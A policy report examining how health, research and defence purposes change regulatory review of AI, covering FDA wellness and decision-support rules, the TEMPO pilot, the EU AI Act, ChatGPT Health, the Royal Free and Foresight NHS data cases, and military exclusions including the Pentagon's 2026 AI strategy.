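A company normally has to ask a regulator before it sells software to diagnose heart disease, whereas developers can usually release a biological AI model without asking. The difference arises because a medical claim brings a product under medical device law in both the United States and Europe. Health is therefore the clearest case in which a beneficial purpose increases scrutiny. But device law does not cover many products that companies market as improving health without claiming to diagnose or treat anything, and companies can often choose which kind of claim to make.

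### Intended use in US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate a disease. In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including wellness software and some *clinical decision support*. Wellness software encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Clinical decision support helps health professionals make decisions about patients.

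The FDA's guidance (2026) lists four conditions that decision-support software must meet to be exempt from regulation. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a lab result or a diagnosis in the patient's record. It must advise a health professional, not a patient. It must also let that professional check the basis for its advice instead of relying on the advice.

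Both of these are scope exclusions. The FDA also uses *enforcement discretion*, meaning it has legal authority over a product but does not intend to enforce some or all of the requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the wellness exclusion covers only software, so a wellness product that includes hardware relies on this discretion. The agency can withdraw enforcement discretion more easily than Congress can repeal an exclusion.

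### One heart program under three labels

Suppose a company writes a program that estimates a person's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history and blood pressure, and first sells it as an app that tells people whether they probably have heart disease. The app is a medical device, so the company normally needs FDA authorization before selling it. The company must also register the product, follow manufacturing rules and report injuries. Most AI devices get authorization through *510(k) clearance*, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

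The company then sells the same calculation to doctors as decision support. One of the FDA's examples is a very similar program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for it, so no official examines it before doctors use it. The FDA does recommend that the maker explain in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how well the program performed in studies.

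Here the doctor's judgement takes the place of FDA review. A doctor can notice that a prediction makes no sense for one patient, but cannot easily tell how often the program is wrong across thousands of patients. The FDA also recognises that people rely too much on automated advice, especially when they are in a hurry, so it treats the same program as a device that needs oversight if it predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours. It does the same if the program uses genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction. Both limits depend on how the program could fail, not on how beneficial its purpose is.

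Finally, the company builds its program into a watch and sells it for wellness. The watch estimates blood pressure with a light sensor and displays it next to sleep and exercise data. The company can keep the sensor and the blood pressure calculation, but it has to drop the heart disease prediction, because a wellness product that senses the body must not name a disease or claim clinical accuracy. FDA officials said at a town hall for industry that the agency does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products comply with its rules on premarket review, injury reports or cybersecurity.

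| Label | FDA review before sale | Who checks the program instead | Injury reports to the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, for patients | Normally required | No substitute needed | Required |
| Decision support, for doctors | None, if it meets the FDA's conditions | The doctor, one patient at a time | Not enforced |
| Wellness, for consumers | None, if low risk | The maker | Not enforced |

The FDA's rules on heart-rate alerts depend heavily on wording. Doctors commonly use a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute as the threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A wellness watch may alert its owner at that threshold, but it should not display the number or name the condition. The FDA's sample message says that the owner's heart rate "was high over the past few days" and suggests seeing a doctor if that is unexpected. A watch that misses a dangerous heartbeat does the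 same harm whether or not its alerts use the word "tachycardia".

A wellness purpose excuses a product from review only if the product is low risk. It must not be invasive or implanted, and it must not use technology that could endanger people without regulatory controls. A glucose monitor with tiny needles does not qualify, even if its maker sells it only to people curious about their diet, and neither does a cosmetic laser that could burn the eyes. The 2017 vaccine exclusion in US biology policy had no comparable limit.

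The FDA officials' examples of excessive risk all involved physical contact with the body. A wrong reading can also be dangerous, for instance if it reassures someone whose blood pressure is very high. The agency expects makers to validate such readings but doesn't specify how. It encourages them to publish the results and may request a summary if they don't.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

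In September 2025, the FDA said that products for measuring blood pressure needed its authorization and were "not low risk", according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*. On 6 January 2026, the agency revised its wellness guidance to allow watches like the one above. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) calls this a departure from the earlier position.

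Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, thinks the FDA is now applying its intended-use policy more faithfully. That is a reasonable view of the purpose test, since someone can want to know their blood pressure without being ill. But the FDA's September objection was also about risk. In the new guidance, the FDA addresses that risk mainly by expecting validated readings, and it lets the maker decide what validation means.

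The FDA revised its decision-support guidance on the same day. Commissioner Marty Makary said the two documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency published both without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes that were more than minor.

Specialists disagree about how much the decision-support rules changed. Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The insurer Medmarc considers the new rules significantly more relaxed (*FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*), and McDermott Will & Schulte concludes that companies can sell more products without premarket review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). These views can both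 be right. The four conditions set by Congress have not changed, but the FDA now uses enforcement discretion for software that gives doctors one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate. This change benefits the heart program, which gives a single prediction.

The FDA also had a legal reason to reduce its oversight. Medmarc reports that in 2024 Senator Bill Cassidy objected that the agency's earlier 2022 guidance on decision-support software departed from the law Congress had passed. If he was right, part of the revision restored an exemption that software makers should already have had.

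### TEMPO: medical claims without prior authorization

Since January 2026, a few companies have been able to apply to make medical claims before getting authorization. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a US manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while doctors use its device to treat patients with specific conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The device must have an intended use "to improve patient outcomes", so a beneficial purpose is a formal condition of entry.

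The pilot is a waiver with several limits. The FDA plans to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Their devices must not present a potential for serious risk, and clinicians must supervise the care. The waiver applies only within ACCESS, a programme in which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for managing chronic conditions. A company that sells the same device for the same purpose outside ACCESS still needs authorization.

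The FDA decides for each device which requirements to waive. The options include premarket authorization and the rules on experimental devices. They may also include informed consent and review by an institutional review board, the committee that normally protects people in medical research. Waiving those last two would be a serious loss, because they protect patients when nobody yet knows how well a device works.

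In return, the FDA looks at evidence that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help patients. It also considers the company's plan for limiting risks, its performance goals and its schedule for reporting injuries and new risks, for example every six months. It expects participants to apply for authorization eventually, using the data they collect. A TEMPO device therefore gets less review than an authorized device but more than a wellness watch, which the FDA does not have to review.

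On 22 July, the FDA (2026) announced Dexcom, a maker of glucose monitors, as the first participant. Dexcom's program gives patients and clinicians data, "AI insights" and advice about nutrition. The company intends it partly to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, which is a medical claim. By September, the other participants were Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a post on a health-technology site.

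Yesil Science reports that critics worry the companies largely define their own safety boundaries, including which patients should not use the product. The FDA's terms partly support this criticism, because manufacturers propose their own risk plans and performance goals. But the agency can ask for more information or reject a company, which it cannot do when a maker calls its product a wellness device. *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the pilot as a route to using devices before authorization. There is still little data to show whether this route is safe. If Dexcom reports every six months, its first report will come in early 2027 at the earliest.

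### The EU's proposed lighter track for medical AI

European law also treats a medical purpose as a reason for more review. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an examination by an outside organization, called a notified body, under the Medical Device Regulation or, for tests on samples such as blood, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Annex I of the AI Act lists both laws, so medical AI that needs this examination is also high-risk under the Act.

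Annex I of the EU AI Act has two sections. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements, while products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, mostly follow their own safety laws. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December, would have moved medical devices from Section A to Section B. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then have applied to these devices only if the Commission adopted further rules applying them.

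Osborne Clarke says the Commission wanted a more coherent and less costly system. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns that complying with both the AI Act and device law would add complexity and delay products. If some of the paperwork really is duplicate, a hospital waiting for a better cancer detector would benefit from avoiding it.

The proposed move would have reduced scrutiny less than it might appear. A notified body would still have examined the cancer detector under device law, whereas the maker of a hiring tool can normally assess its own product. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, adds that the Commission would have had to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing further rules for medical devices. Patients could have lost the guarantee that AI-specific duties, such as those on training data and human oversight, would apply from a fixed date.

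Lawmakers rejected the move. Gleiss Lutz reports that on 7 May 2026, in negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the Council and the European Parliament agreed to keep medical devices in Section A. The Omnibus did exempt machinery from most of the Act, so the lighter track went to an industry without a health purpose.

Medical AI benefited from the general delay of the high-risk duties, which were postponed to August 2028 for medical AI. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD considered this delay the most important part of the plans for medical AI, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Until August 2028, a new AI device in Europe still needs the review that device law requires. The rest of the December proposal is a separate bill that would simplify device law itself.

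### ChatGPT Health

Consumer chatbots are harder to classify than a watch or a cancer detector, because people can ask them anything. More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day, according to OpenAI figures in Salon's *Is ChatGPT Health the new WebMD?* (2026). On 7 January 2026, the company announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records and data from wellness apps. OpenAI said the service would support medical care, not replace it, and was not for "diagnosis or treatment".

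A disclaimer like this helps a company, but the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that a maker's own claims about intended use are not enough to escape FDA regulation. It notes that OpenAI promises to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, and that its advertisements do not mention safeguards against using the product to diagnose a mystery illness.

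Neither the decision-support exclusion nor the wellness exclusion fits the product well. The first covers advice to professionals, and the FDA treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device. The second requires software to be unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, which is difficult for a tool that reads medical records. OpenAI could argue that explaining what a cholesterol test measures is education, not a recommendation. That argument is weaker if the chatbot reads someone's records and tells them they don't need to see a doctor.

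OpenAI did not present ChatGPT Health as a medical device, so the main review before launch was its own. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries worked with the company and reviewed over 600,000 model outputs during development. OpenAI ran this process and decided when the product was ready. No clinician reviews the answers in real time, and HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, typically does not apply to such consumer products.

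Ordinary ChatGPT already answered health questions without FDA review. Adding the word "health" therefore did not bring in a regulator, though a claim to diagnose would have. This gives a company a reason to attract people with health problems while saying its product is not meant for diagnosis, even though many of them want to use it for that.

Reviewing a chatbot's answers may also miss problems that appear when people use it. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or a source of their choice, usually a search engine. When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots diagnosed 95% of the conditions and recommended the right next step 56% of the time. When participants described the scenarios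 in their own words, those figures fell to 34% and 44%.

Participants who used chatbots did no better than the control group. They often left out information the chatbots needed, and small changes in wording could change the advice dramatically. The study did not test ChatGPT Health, and newer chatbots may be better at getting missing details from users. Still, reviewers have to test a health chatbot with ordinary people to know whether it is safe, and no rule clearly requires OpenAI to do that.

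The FDA is still working out how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" and possible benefits (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The Congressional Research Service had noted in February that the new wellness guidance does not specifically address AI products, which leaves developers of wellness chatbots unsure which rules apply.

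### Recalls and the case for lighter rules

Even a product that goes through FDA review may have had little clinical testing. The research letter *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized up to November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them, or about 6%, were involved in 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorization.

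Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, a Johns Hopkins professor who worked on the study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This is partly because 510(k) clearance, the usual route to market, does not require a prospective study, in which researchers test a device on new patients and follow the results.

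A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. But a second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, found a similar pattern among 903 authorized AI devices. Devices with no information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Problems with incorrect use were associated with about 3.3 times the rate of recall, though the 95% interval is wide (0.97 to 10.71) and includes 1, which would mean no difference.

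Neither study shows that missing trials caused the recalls, because untested devices may differ from tested ones in other ways, such as the type of product or its maker. A recall doesn't mean that anyone was injured, and it can be a sign of good monitoring, since somebody has to notice the fault. The FDA does not check whether makers of wellness products report injuries, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure for those products, and judging safety by recalls would make the least monitored products look the safest.

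Most authorized AI devices did not have to go through years of clinical trials, so the delay they face is usually much shorter. This weakens one argument for TEMPO. Yesil Science reports that supporters say generative AI changes so quickly that a product would be out of date after years of trials. That argument works better against a future rule that required a long trial for every update.

Access to care is a stronger reason for less review. When the FDA launched TEMPO, Makary said that the pilot supported tools that could improve care for millions of Americans. Clinicians are in short supply, and a patient with no doctor nearby may have to choose between an imperfect app and nothing. A slow review can harm such a patient in ways that recall figures don't measure. How much harm it does depends on whether the app works, and in the UK experiment people using chatbots did about as well as people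 using a search engine.

The early recalls suggest that monitoring in the first year matters however much review a device gets before release. The FDA asks companies in its TEMPO pilot to plan for this monitoring, and ordinary device law requires companies to report injuries. Products under the wellness policy get the weakest monitoring, although they may reach far more people than those in TEMPO, which has about forty manufacturers. The FDA could keep its quick route for low-risk watches and still enforce injury reporting, since reporting would not delay any product's release.

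## Health data: the Royal Free and Foresight projects in the NHS

Medical device law applies once a company wants to market a product for a medical use. Developers often need patients' records before then to build and test the product, and a health purpose can reduce review at this stage. This happened in the Royal Free and Foresight projects in England's National Health Service (NHS). Each relied on a permission tied to a particular health purpose, and outsiders later objected that the project had skipped a review.

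### "Direct care" at the Royal Free

On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, signed an agreement that let Google's AI company DeepMind process its patients' records. DeepMind was developing Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The agreement covered about 1.6 million partial records with identifiable information on people treated in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and did not use machine learning.

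Hospitals normally need a patient's consent or special approval to share identifiable records. The main exception is *direct care*. When a family doctor (GP) refers someone to a surgeon, the patient expects the surgeon to see the notes, so the law treats consent as implied. Researchers cannot rely on this exception, so to get identifiable records without asking the patients, they need approval from an ethics committee and a separate approval to set aside confidentiality. The Royal Free classed its work with DeepMind as direct care, which meant it needed neither approval.

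The trust argued that Streams needed old records because doctors detect acute kidney injury by comparing a blood test with the patient's earlier results, and any former patient might come back. But when the trust shared the records, no doctor was using Streams to treat anyone. The National Data Guardian (2016), an official who advises on the confidentiality of patient data, told the data protection regulator that implied consent was "not an appropriate legal basis" because the trust had tested only a prototype on a small scale. The National Data Guardian also wrote to the medical device regulator, adding that the trust had made too little effort to inform patients or let them object.

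In a February 2017 letter to the trust, reported by DOTmed, the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, wrote that work to develop new technology is not direct care, "even if the intended end result" is direct care. Under this rule, the legal basis depends on what a project is doing now, not on the good its product may do later. In July 2016, nine months after the agreement, the independent reviewers DeepMind had appointed to examine its use of patient data were still asking about the definition of direct care, in an email that Caldicott (2016) passed on to the trust.

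The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Its statement, ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), says the trust had not adequately told patients that their data would be part of a test. The ICO was also not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records. The trust had to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust was by then using Streams lawfully.

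The ICO imposed no fine. A fine would have required it to show that the breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and A&O Shearman doubted that it could have done so (*ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, 2017). Doctors had started using Streams in January 2017 and were able to continue. DeepMind faced no penalty either. An independent review found that it had not broken the law because it was a "processor", which handles data on another organisation's instructions, rather than a "controller", which decides how to use the data (IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law*).

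Evidence of the app's benefit came later and was mixed. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management in hospital emergency admissions* (Connell et al., 2019) compared patients before and after the Royal Free introduced Streams, with a second hospital as a control. Staff recognised kidney injury more reliably, but patients' kidneys were no more likely to recover. The trust introduced a specialist response team along with the app, so the study cannot separate their effects.

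Patients did not win compensation. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million people whose records were shared. He dropped his first claim, under data protection law, after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass action against Google in 2021. His second, for misuse of private information, failed in the High Court in May 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in December 2024. Because he sued for everyone at once, he could rely only on what all the cases had in common. The judges held that this was too little to give every patient a viable claim, but they did not rule that the sharing had been lawful.

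### Foresight and the Covid-19 permission

Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. *Foresight* (2022) describes the first version, which was trained on records from two London NHS trusts and a US hospital. In 2023, a team from University College London and King's College London began a national version. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the team trained it on the records of about 57 million people, covering over 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023.

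Other sources give lower figures. Ellershaw, one of the researchers, gives about 8 billion events in slides (2025) and 51 million patients in a poster. The campaign group medConfidential gives 55 million patients. The figures may differ because some counts exclude incomplete records, but they are all similar in scale.

Some of the records came from a collection that the NHS set up in 2020 for Covid-19 purposes only. It holds the coded GP history of nearly every patient in England. The NHS shared these records with a university consortium, led by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), that was studying heart disease and Covid-19. The health minister Merron (2025) says in *Medical Records* that the sharing agreement predates both NHS England's takeover of the NHS's data agency in 2023 and its current review body, the Advisory Group for Data.

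Foresight was one of many projects under this agreement. The fullest account of how these projects gained approval is a complaint to the ICO, medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It is a hostile source, but it quotes official minutes and the consortium's own procedures. A panel with members from the doctors' bodies discussed the overall Covid-19 programme in June 2020 and July 2021. After that, researchers sent each new proposal to a board within the consortium, which took about a month on average to decide. medConfidential found no mention of an AI model in the minutes of the doctors' panel or the Advisory Group from before the public announcement.

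The developers announced Foresight in early May 2025. Later that month, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The doctors said they had not known anyone was using the Covid-19 records to train an AI model. They asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the ICO. By early June, NHS England had paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it (Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

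NHS England also ended the consortium's power to approve its own projects. The pending ones went to the Advisory Group for Data, which did not support most of them at first, according to medConfidential. This is the best evidence that the missing review would have mattered, because independent reviewers asked more of projects that the internal board had already passed.

### The developers' defence

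The developers' main defence was that the data was safe. NHS England had removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers. Only approved researchers could use the records, and neither the records nor the trained model could leave NHS England's secure computing environment. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model. Members of the public had helped approve the project.

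These protections were much stronger than those at the Royal Free, but removing names does not make a medical history anonymous. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. The dates are probably unique to her, so someone who knew them could find her record and read the rest of it. Under the ICO's guidance, such data is personal data, although a government minister described the Foresight records as "anonymised".

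The developers also said that Foresight was Covid-19 research. medConfidential argues that they hastily added this claim when doctors complained. That seems too strong, since Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported on 8 May, before the pause, that the model was limited to Covid-19 research. The team also tested the model on direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19. The virus affects people with many other conditions, which gave the team a scientific reason to include their full histories.

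The permission limited researchers to questions about Covid-19, but a model trained on more than 40,000 types of medical event could predict far more than that. NHS England's case study listed uses beyond Covid-19 as a next step. Those uses would have been function creep, and they would have required little new technical work because the general model already existed.

As a third defence, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions, and the ICO agreed that HDR UK was not a controller, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. medConfidential says that a paper by the researchers contradicts this, because it lists HDR UK as the contact for people who want access. A contact address is weak evidence of control, but the consortium's written procedure is stronger, because under it the consortium's own board "decides whether each project is approved".

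medConfidential reports that the ICO also accepted Foresight as a Covid-19 project but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. Outsiders cannot easily check this account. The investigation report does not appear to be public, and in September 2025 the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)).

Foresight was still paused in late 2026. The researchers reported in an August 2026 preprint that, before the pause, they had trained several versions and run initial tests but had not asked to export any results. They have not since applied to the Advisory Group for approval, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). No independently checked results therefore support the 2025 announcement that the model could "transform patient care". In 2026 the government also issued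 a new direction that allows wider use of the Covid-19 GP records, so a future project may not need a Covid-19 purpose.

### Did the health purpose cause the lighter review?

| | Royal Free | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose that gave permission | Direct care | Covid-19 research |
| Actual work | Testing an app | Training a general model of medical histories |
| Missing review | Research and confidentiality approvals | Project review by the Advisory Group and the doctors' panel |
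| Where the data went | Identifiable records to DeepMind | De-identified records in an NHS environment |
| Time before outsiders objected | About 7 months | About 2 years |
| Consequence | Undertaking, no fine | Pause, and an end to self-approval |

The Royal Free and Foresight projects both got less review than ordinary research on patient records, which also has a beneficial purpose. The difference came from the narrower labels "direct care" and "Covid-19" rather than from the general label "health". Other health research is a better comparison than commercial projects, which would reveal little because a company that wanted to set insurance prices could not have obtained either set of records.

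The Royal Free trust relied on implied consent for the data transfer by calling it direct care. It could not have done so if it had called the same transfer a software test. The exception for direct care is sensible, since a surgeon should not need an ethics committee's permission to read a referral. But the trust applied it to work that was not yet care, and nobody had to approve that choice in advance.

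Foresight is a more complicated case because a Covid-19 purpose did not always lead to light review. Researchers also used GP records for Covid-19 work through OpenSAFELY, a separate platform, and medConfidential says those projects went through normal scrutiny. The immediate cause of Foresight's light review was the consortium's power to approve its own work. That power covered more than 100 projects, most of them unrelated to generative AI, which suggests that data governance was weak in general.

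The emergency helps explain why the consortium could approve its own projects. Even medConfidential considers the arrangement reasonable in 2020, when researchers needed answers within weeks. But it continued until June 2025, long after the emergency had ended. The 2024 US policy on dangerous biology research limited its emergency suspensions to 180 days unless an official renewed them. A similar limit in England would have required someone to decide, before Foresight began in 2023, whether the consortium should keep this power.

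The bodies responsible for review did not discover either problem. Journalists at *New Scientist* obtained the Royal Free agreement in 2016 and showed that it covered far more data than Google had suggested in its announcement, including patients' locations and details about visitors, as The Independent recounts. The doctors' bodies objected to Foresight only after its developers publicised it. A similar project that sought no publicity might have continued longer.

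There is no public evidence that either project injured a patient or leaked a record. This is fairly reassuring for Foresight, because the model stayed in a monitored environment and no doctor used it, but less so for the Royal Free, where a private company held identifiable records. Patients in both cases lost the chance to object to a use they had not been told about. Pulse reported that, in the Foresight dispute, the chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners warned that a lack of patient trust would undermine any advances in AI.

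Generative models can memorise parts of their training data, and medConfidential says the Foresight team had not assessed whether its model had memorised patients' information. The secure environment contains that risk for now, but anyone who wants to use the model in hospitals will have to test for memorisation first.

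## National defence: legal exclusions and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

The Royal Free and Foresight projects needed permission to use patients' records, but Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI that serves only national defence from the whole law. US rules on federal agencies' use of AI contain a comparable exclusion, and since January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders have tried to speed up the military's own reviews. Some military AI helps to choose targets, so its mistakes can do more harm than those of most AI covered by the civilian rules. But armed forces have long-established procedures for testing weapons, which could make up for some of the missing rules.

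### What "exclusively" means in the AI Act

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Vogiatzoglou, 2024, *The AI Act National Security Exception*). The exclusion applies equally to armies, intelligence services and private contractors.

The accompanying recital, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, deals with systems that have both military and civilian uses. Suppose a company writes a program that recognises faces in drone footage. The table applies the recital to four uses of the program.

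| Use of the program | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells it only to the army | No |
| The company sells it to both the army and the police | Yes, and the company must make it comply |
| The company sells it to the police, and the army later uses it too | Yes for the police, no for the army |
| The army lends its own program to the police for a week | Yes for that week, and the police must make it comply |

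An army can therefore use an ordinary civilian program without the Act applying. This makes the defence exclusion broader than the research exemption, which does not cover a commercial tool that a university uses only for research.

Police who borrow a military AI system will find it hard to comply with the AI Act, because they would need records of design choices and training data that the Act did not require anyone to keep while the system was purely military. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, ask what would guarantee compliance and what would happen without it. Recital 24 answers neither question, and recitals are not binding.

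The exclusion already affects the Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025. Social scoring is illegal under the Act for a tax office, but not for an intelligence service that does it purely for national security. The exclusion will start to affect the high-risk duties when they begin in December 2027. Its largest effect on outside checking will then be on biometric systems like the face-recognition program. An outside examiner may have to assess the police version, but the Act will not require anyone to assess a version made only for the army.

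### Reasons for the exclusion, and objections

EU lawmakers justified the AI Act's exclusion partly by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's Court of Justice has read this article narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telecoms data, it held that EU law still applies when governments make private companies help with national security. On that reading, only purely governmental activity falls outside EU law, but the AI Act's exclusion also covers private companies.

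Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion therefore conflicts with the case law, and that the court could one day narrow it. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more cautiously that the treaty did not require lawmakers to exempt these systems. Their conclusion is easier to defend, because the 2020 case concerned companies that EU law already regulated. In the AI Act, lawmakers chose not to regulate, and a court would need some further reason to say that they had to regulate. But if lawmakers chose the exclusion, they need a better justification for it than the treaty.

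Lawmakers also considered international law a more suitable framework for lethal force. Constantino and van der Linden list the treaties that would apply, from the Hague Regulations of 1907 to the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. These treaties govern how armed forces fight, for example by requiring soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, which a commander who relies on faulty software may fail to do. But the treaties set no standards for training data or error rates, and tribunals usually enforce them years after the harm, if at all. The AI Act's main duties apply before anyone uses a system, when the harm is still preventable.

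The recital also mentions the "operational needs" of security services, the most obvious of which is secrecy. A public register of an intelligence agency's AI tools would help the people the agency is watching. But secrecy does not require a complete exclusion. The AI Act's register already has a non-public section for police and border systems, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, so few outsiders would see the documents. Secrecy can also make a system less safe. Constantino and van der Linden worry that secrecy policies keep intelligence tools from being properly tested for security flaws.

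National law can provide some substitute review. A 2017 statute requires the Dutch intelligence service to use accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithms. Constantino and van der Linden compare these requirements with the AI Act's, but doubt that every member state has equally good rules. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as an example of governments invoking national security to avoid EU oversight. She adds that EU data protection law still applies when the data came from private companies or the police. The European Convention on Human Rights also covers national security, although the Council of Europe's newer AI treaty excludes it.

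Civil-society groups fear that governments will stretch the term "national security", for instance to cover border control. One of them, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022), objected that an early draft of the Act left unclear whether the exclusion covered systems that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armies, or military work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. Under the final text and recital, the exclusion seems to cover both.

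The Court of Justice has tried to distinguish threats to national security, which it considers serious and either present or foreseeable, from threats to public security, which it considers general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer cannot apply this test before selling a system. A program that scans footage from border cameras might serve national security during one crisis and ordinary policing for the rest of the year.

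She expects few companies to rely on the exclusion, because systems that only security agencies can buy may not be profitable. This seems doubtful, at least for large suppliers. The American AI company Anthropic has had separate models for national security customers since at least March 2025, and that July the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). European agencies have less to spend, but they could buy similar products.

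### US rules for civilian and national security systems

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets requirements for federal agencies that use *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, give affected people a way to appeal and ensure that a human can intervene. If the agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Agencies do most of this checking themselves, so high-impact AI may get no outside examination.

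Memorandum M-25-21 does not apply to AI in *national security systems*. US law defines these by what they do, so they include systems for intelligence, commanding forces and weapons, but not for routine business such as payroll. The memorandum would normally apply if the Pentagon used AI to reject job applicants, but not if it used AI to recommend targets, even though a mistake there could kill people.

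In October 2024, the Biden administration wrote a separate AI framework for national security systems, which prohibited some uses and required risk assessments and testing for others. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered his staff to bring all of the department's existing AI guidance into line with a new strategy, so it is unclear how much of the framework still constrains the Pentagon. That strategy and the department's own directives on weapons are now the most important rules for military AI.

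### Hegseth's AI strategy

In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) set out how it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth told officials to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define *alignment*. In AI research, it usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, in which case he was accepting less reliable systems in exchange for speed. It can also mean agreement between departments. His only evidence that moving too slowly is the greater danger was that military AI is a race.

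Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that lists test and evaluation alongside data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw the testing rules themselves as an obstacle, although the sentence can be read more generously as a call to remove obstacles to testing.

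The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and have the power to waive non-statutory requirements. The board cannot waive laws passed by Congress, but it can waive internal policies, which include many of the Pentagon's safety rules. The memorandum does not require the board to justify its waivers in writing, limit how long they last or publish them. Other purpose-based waivers have had stricter conditions, such as the 180-day limit on emergency suspensions in the 2024 US biology policy.

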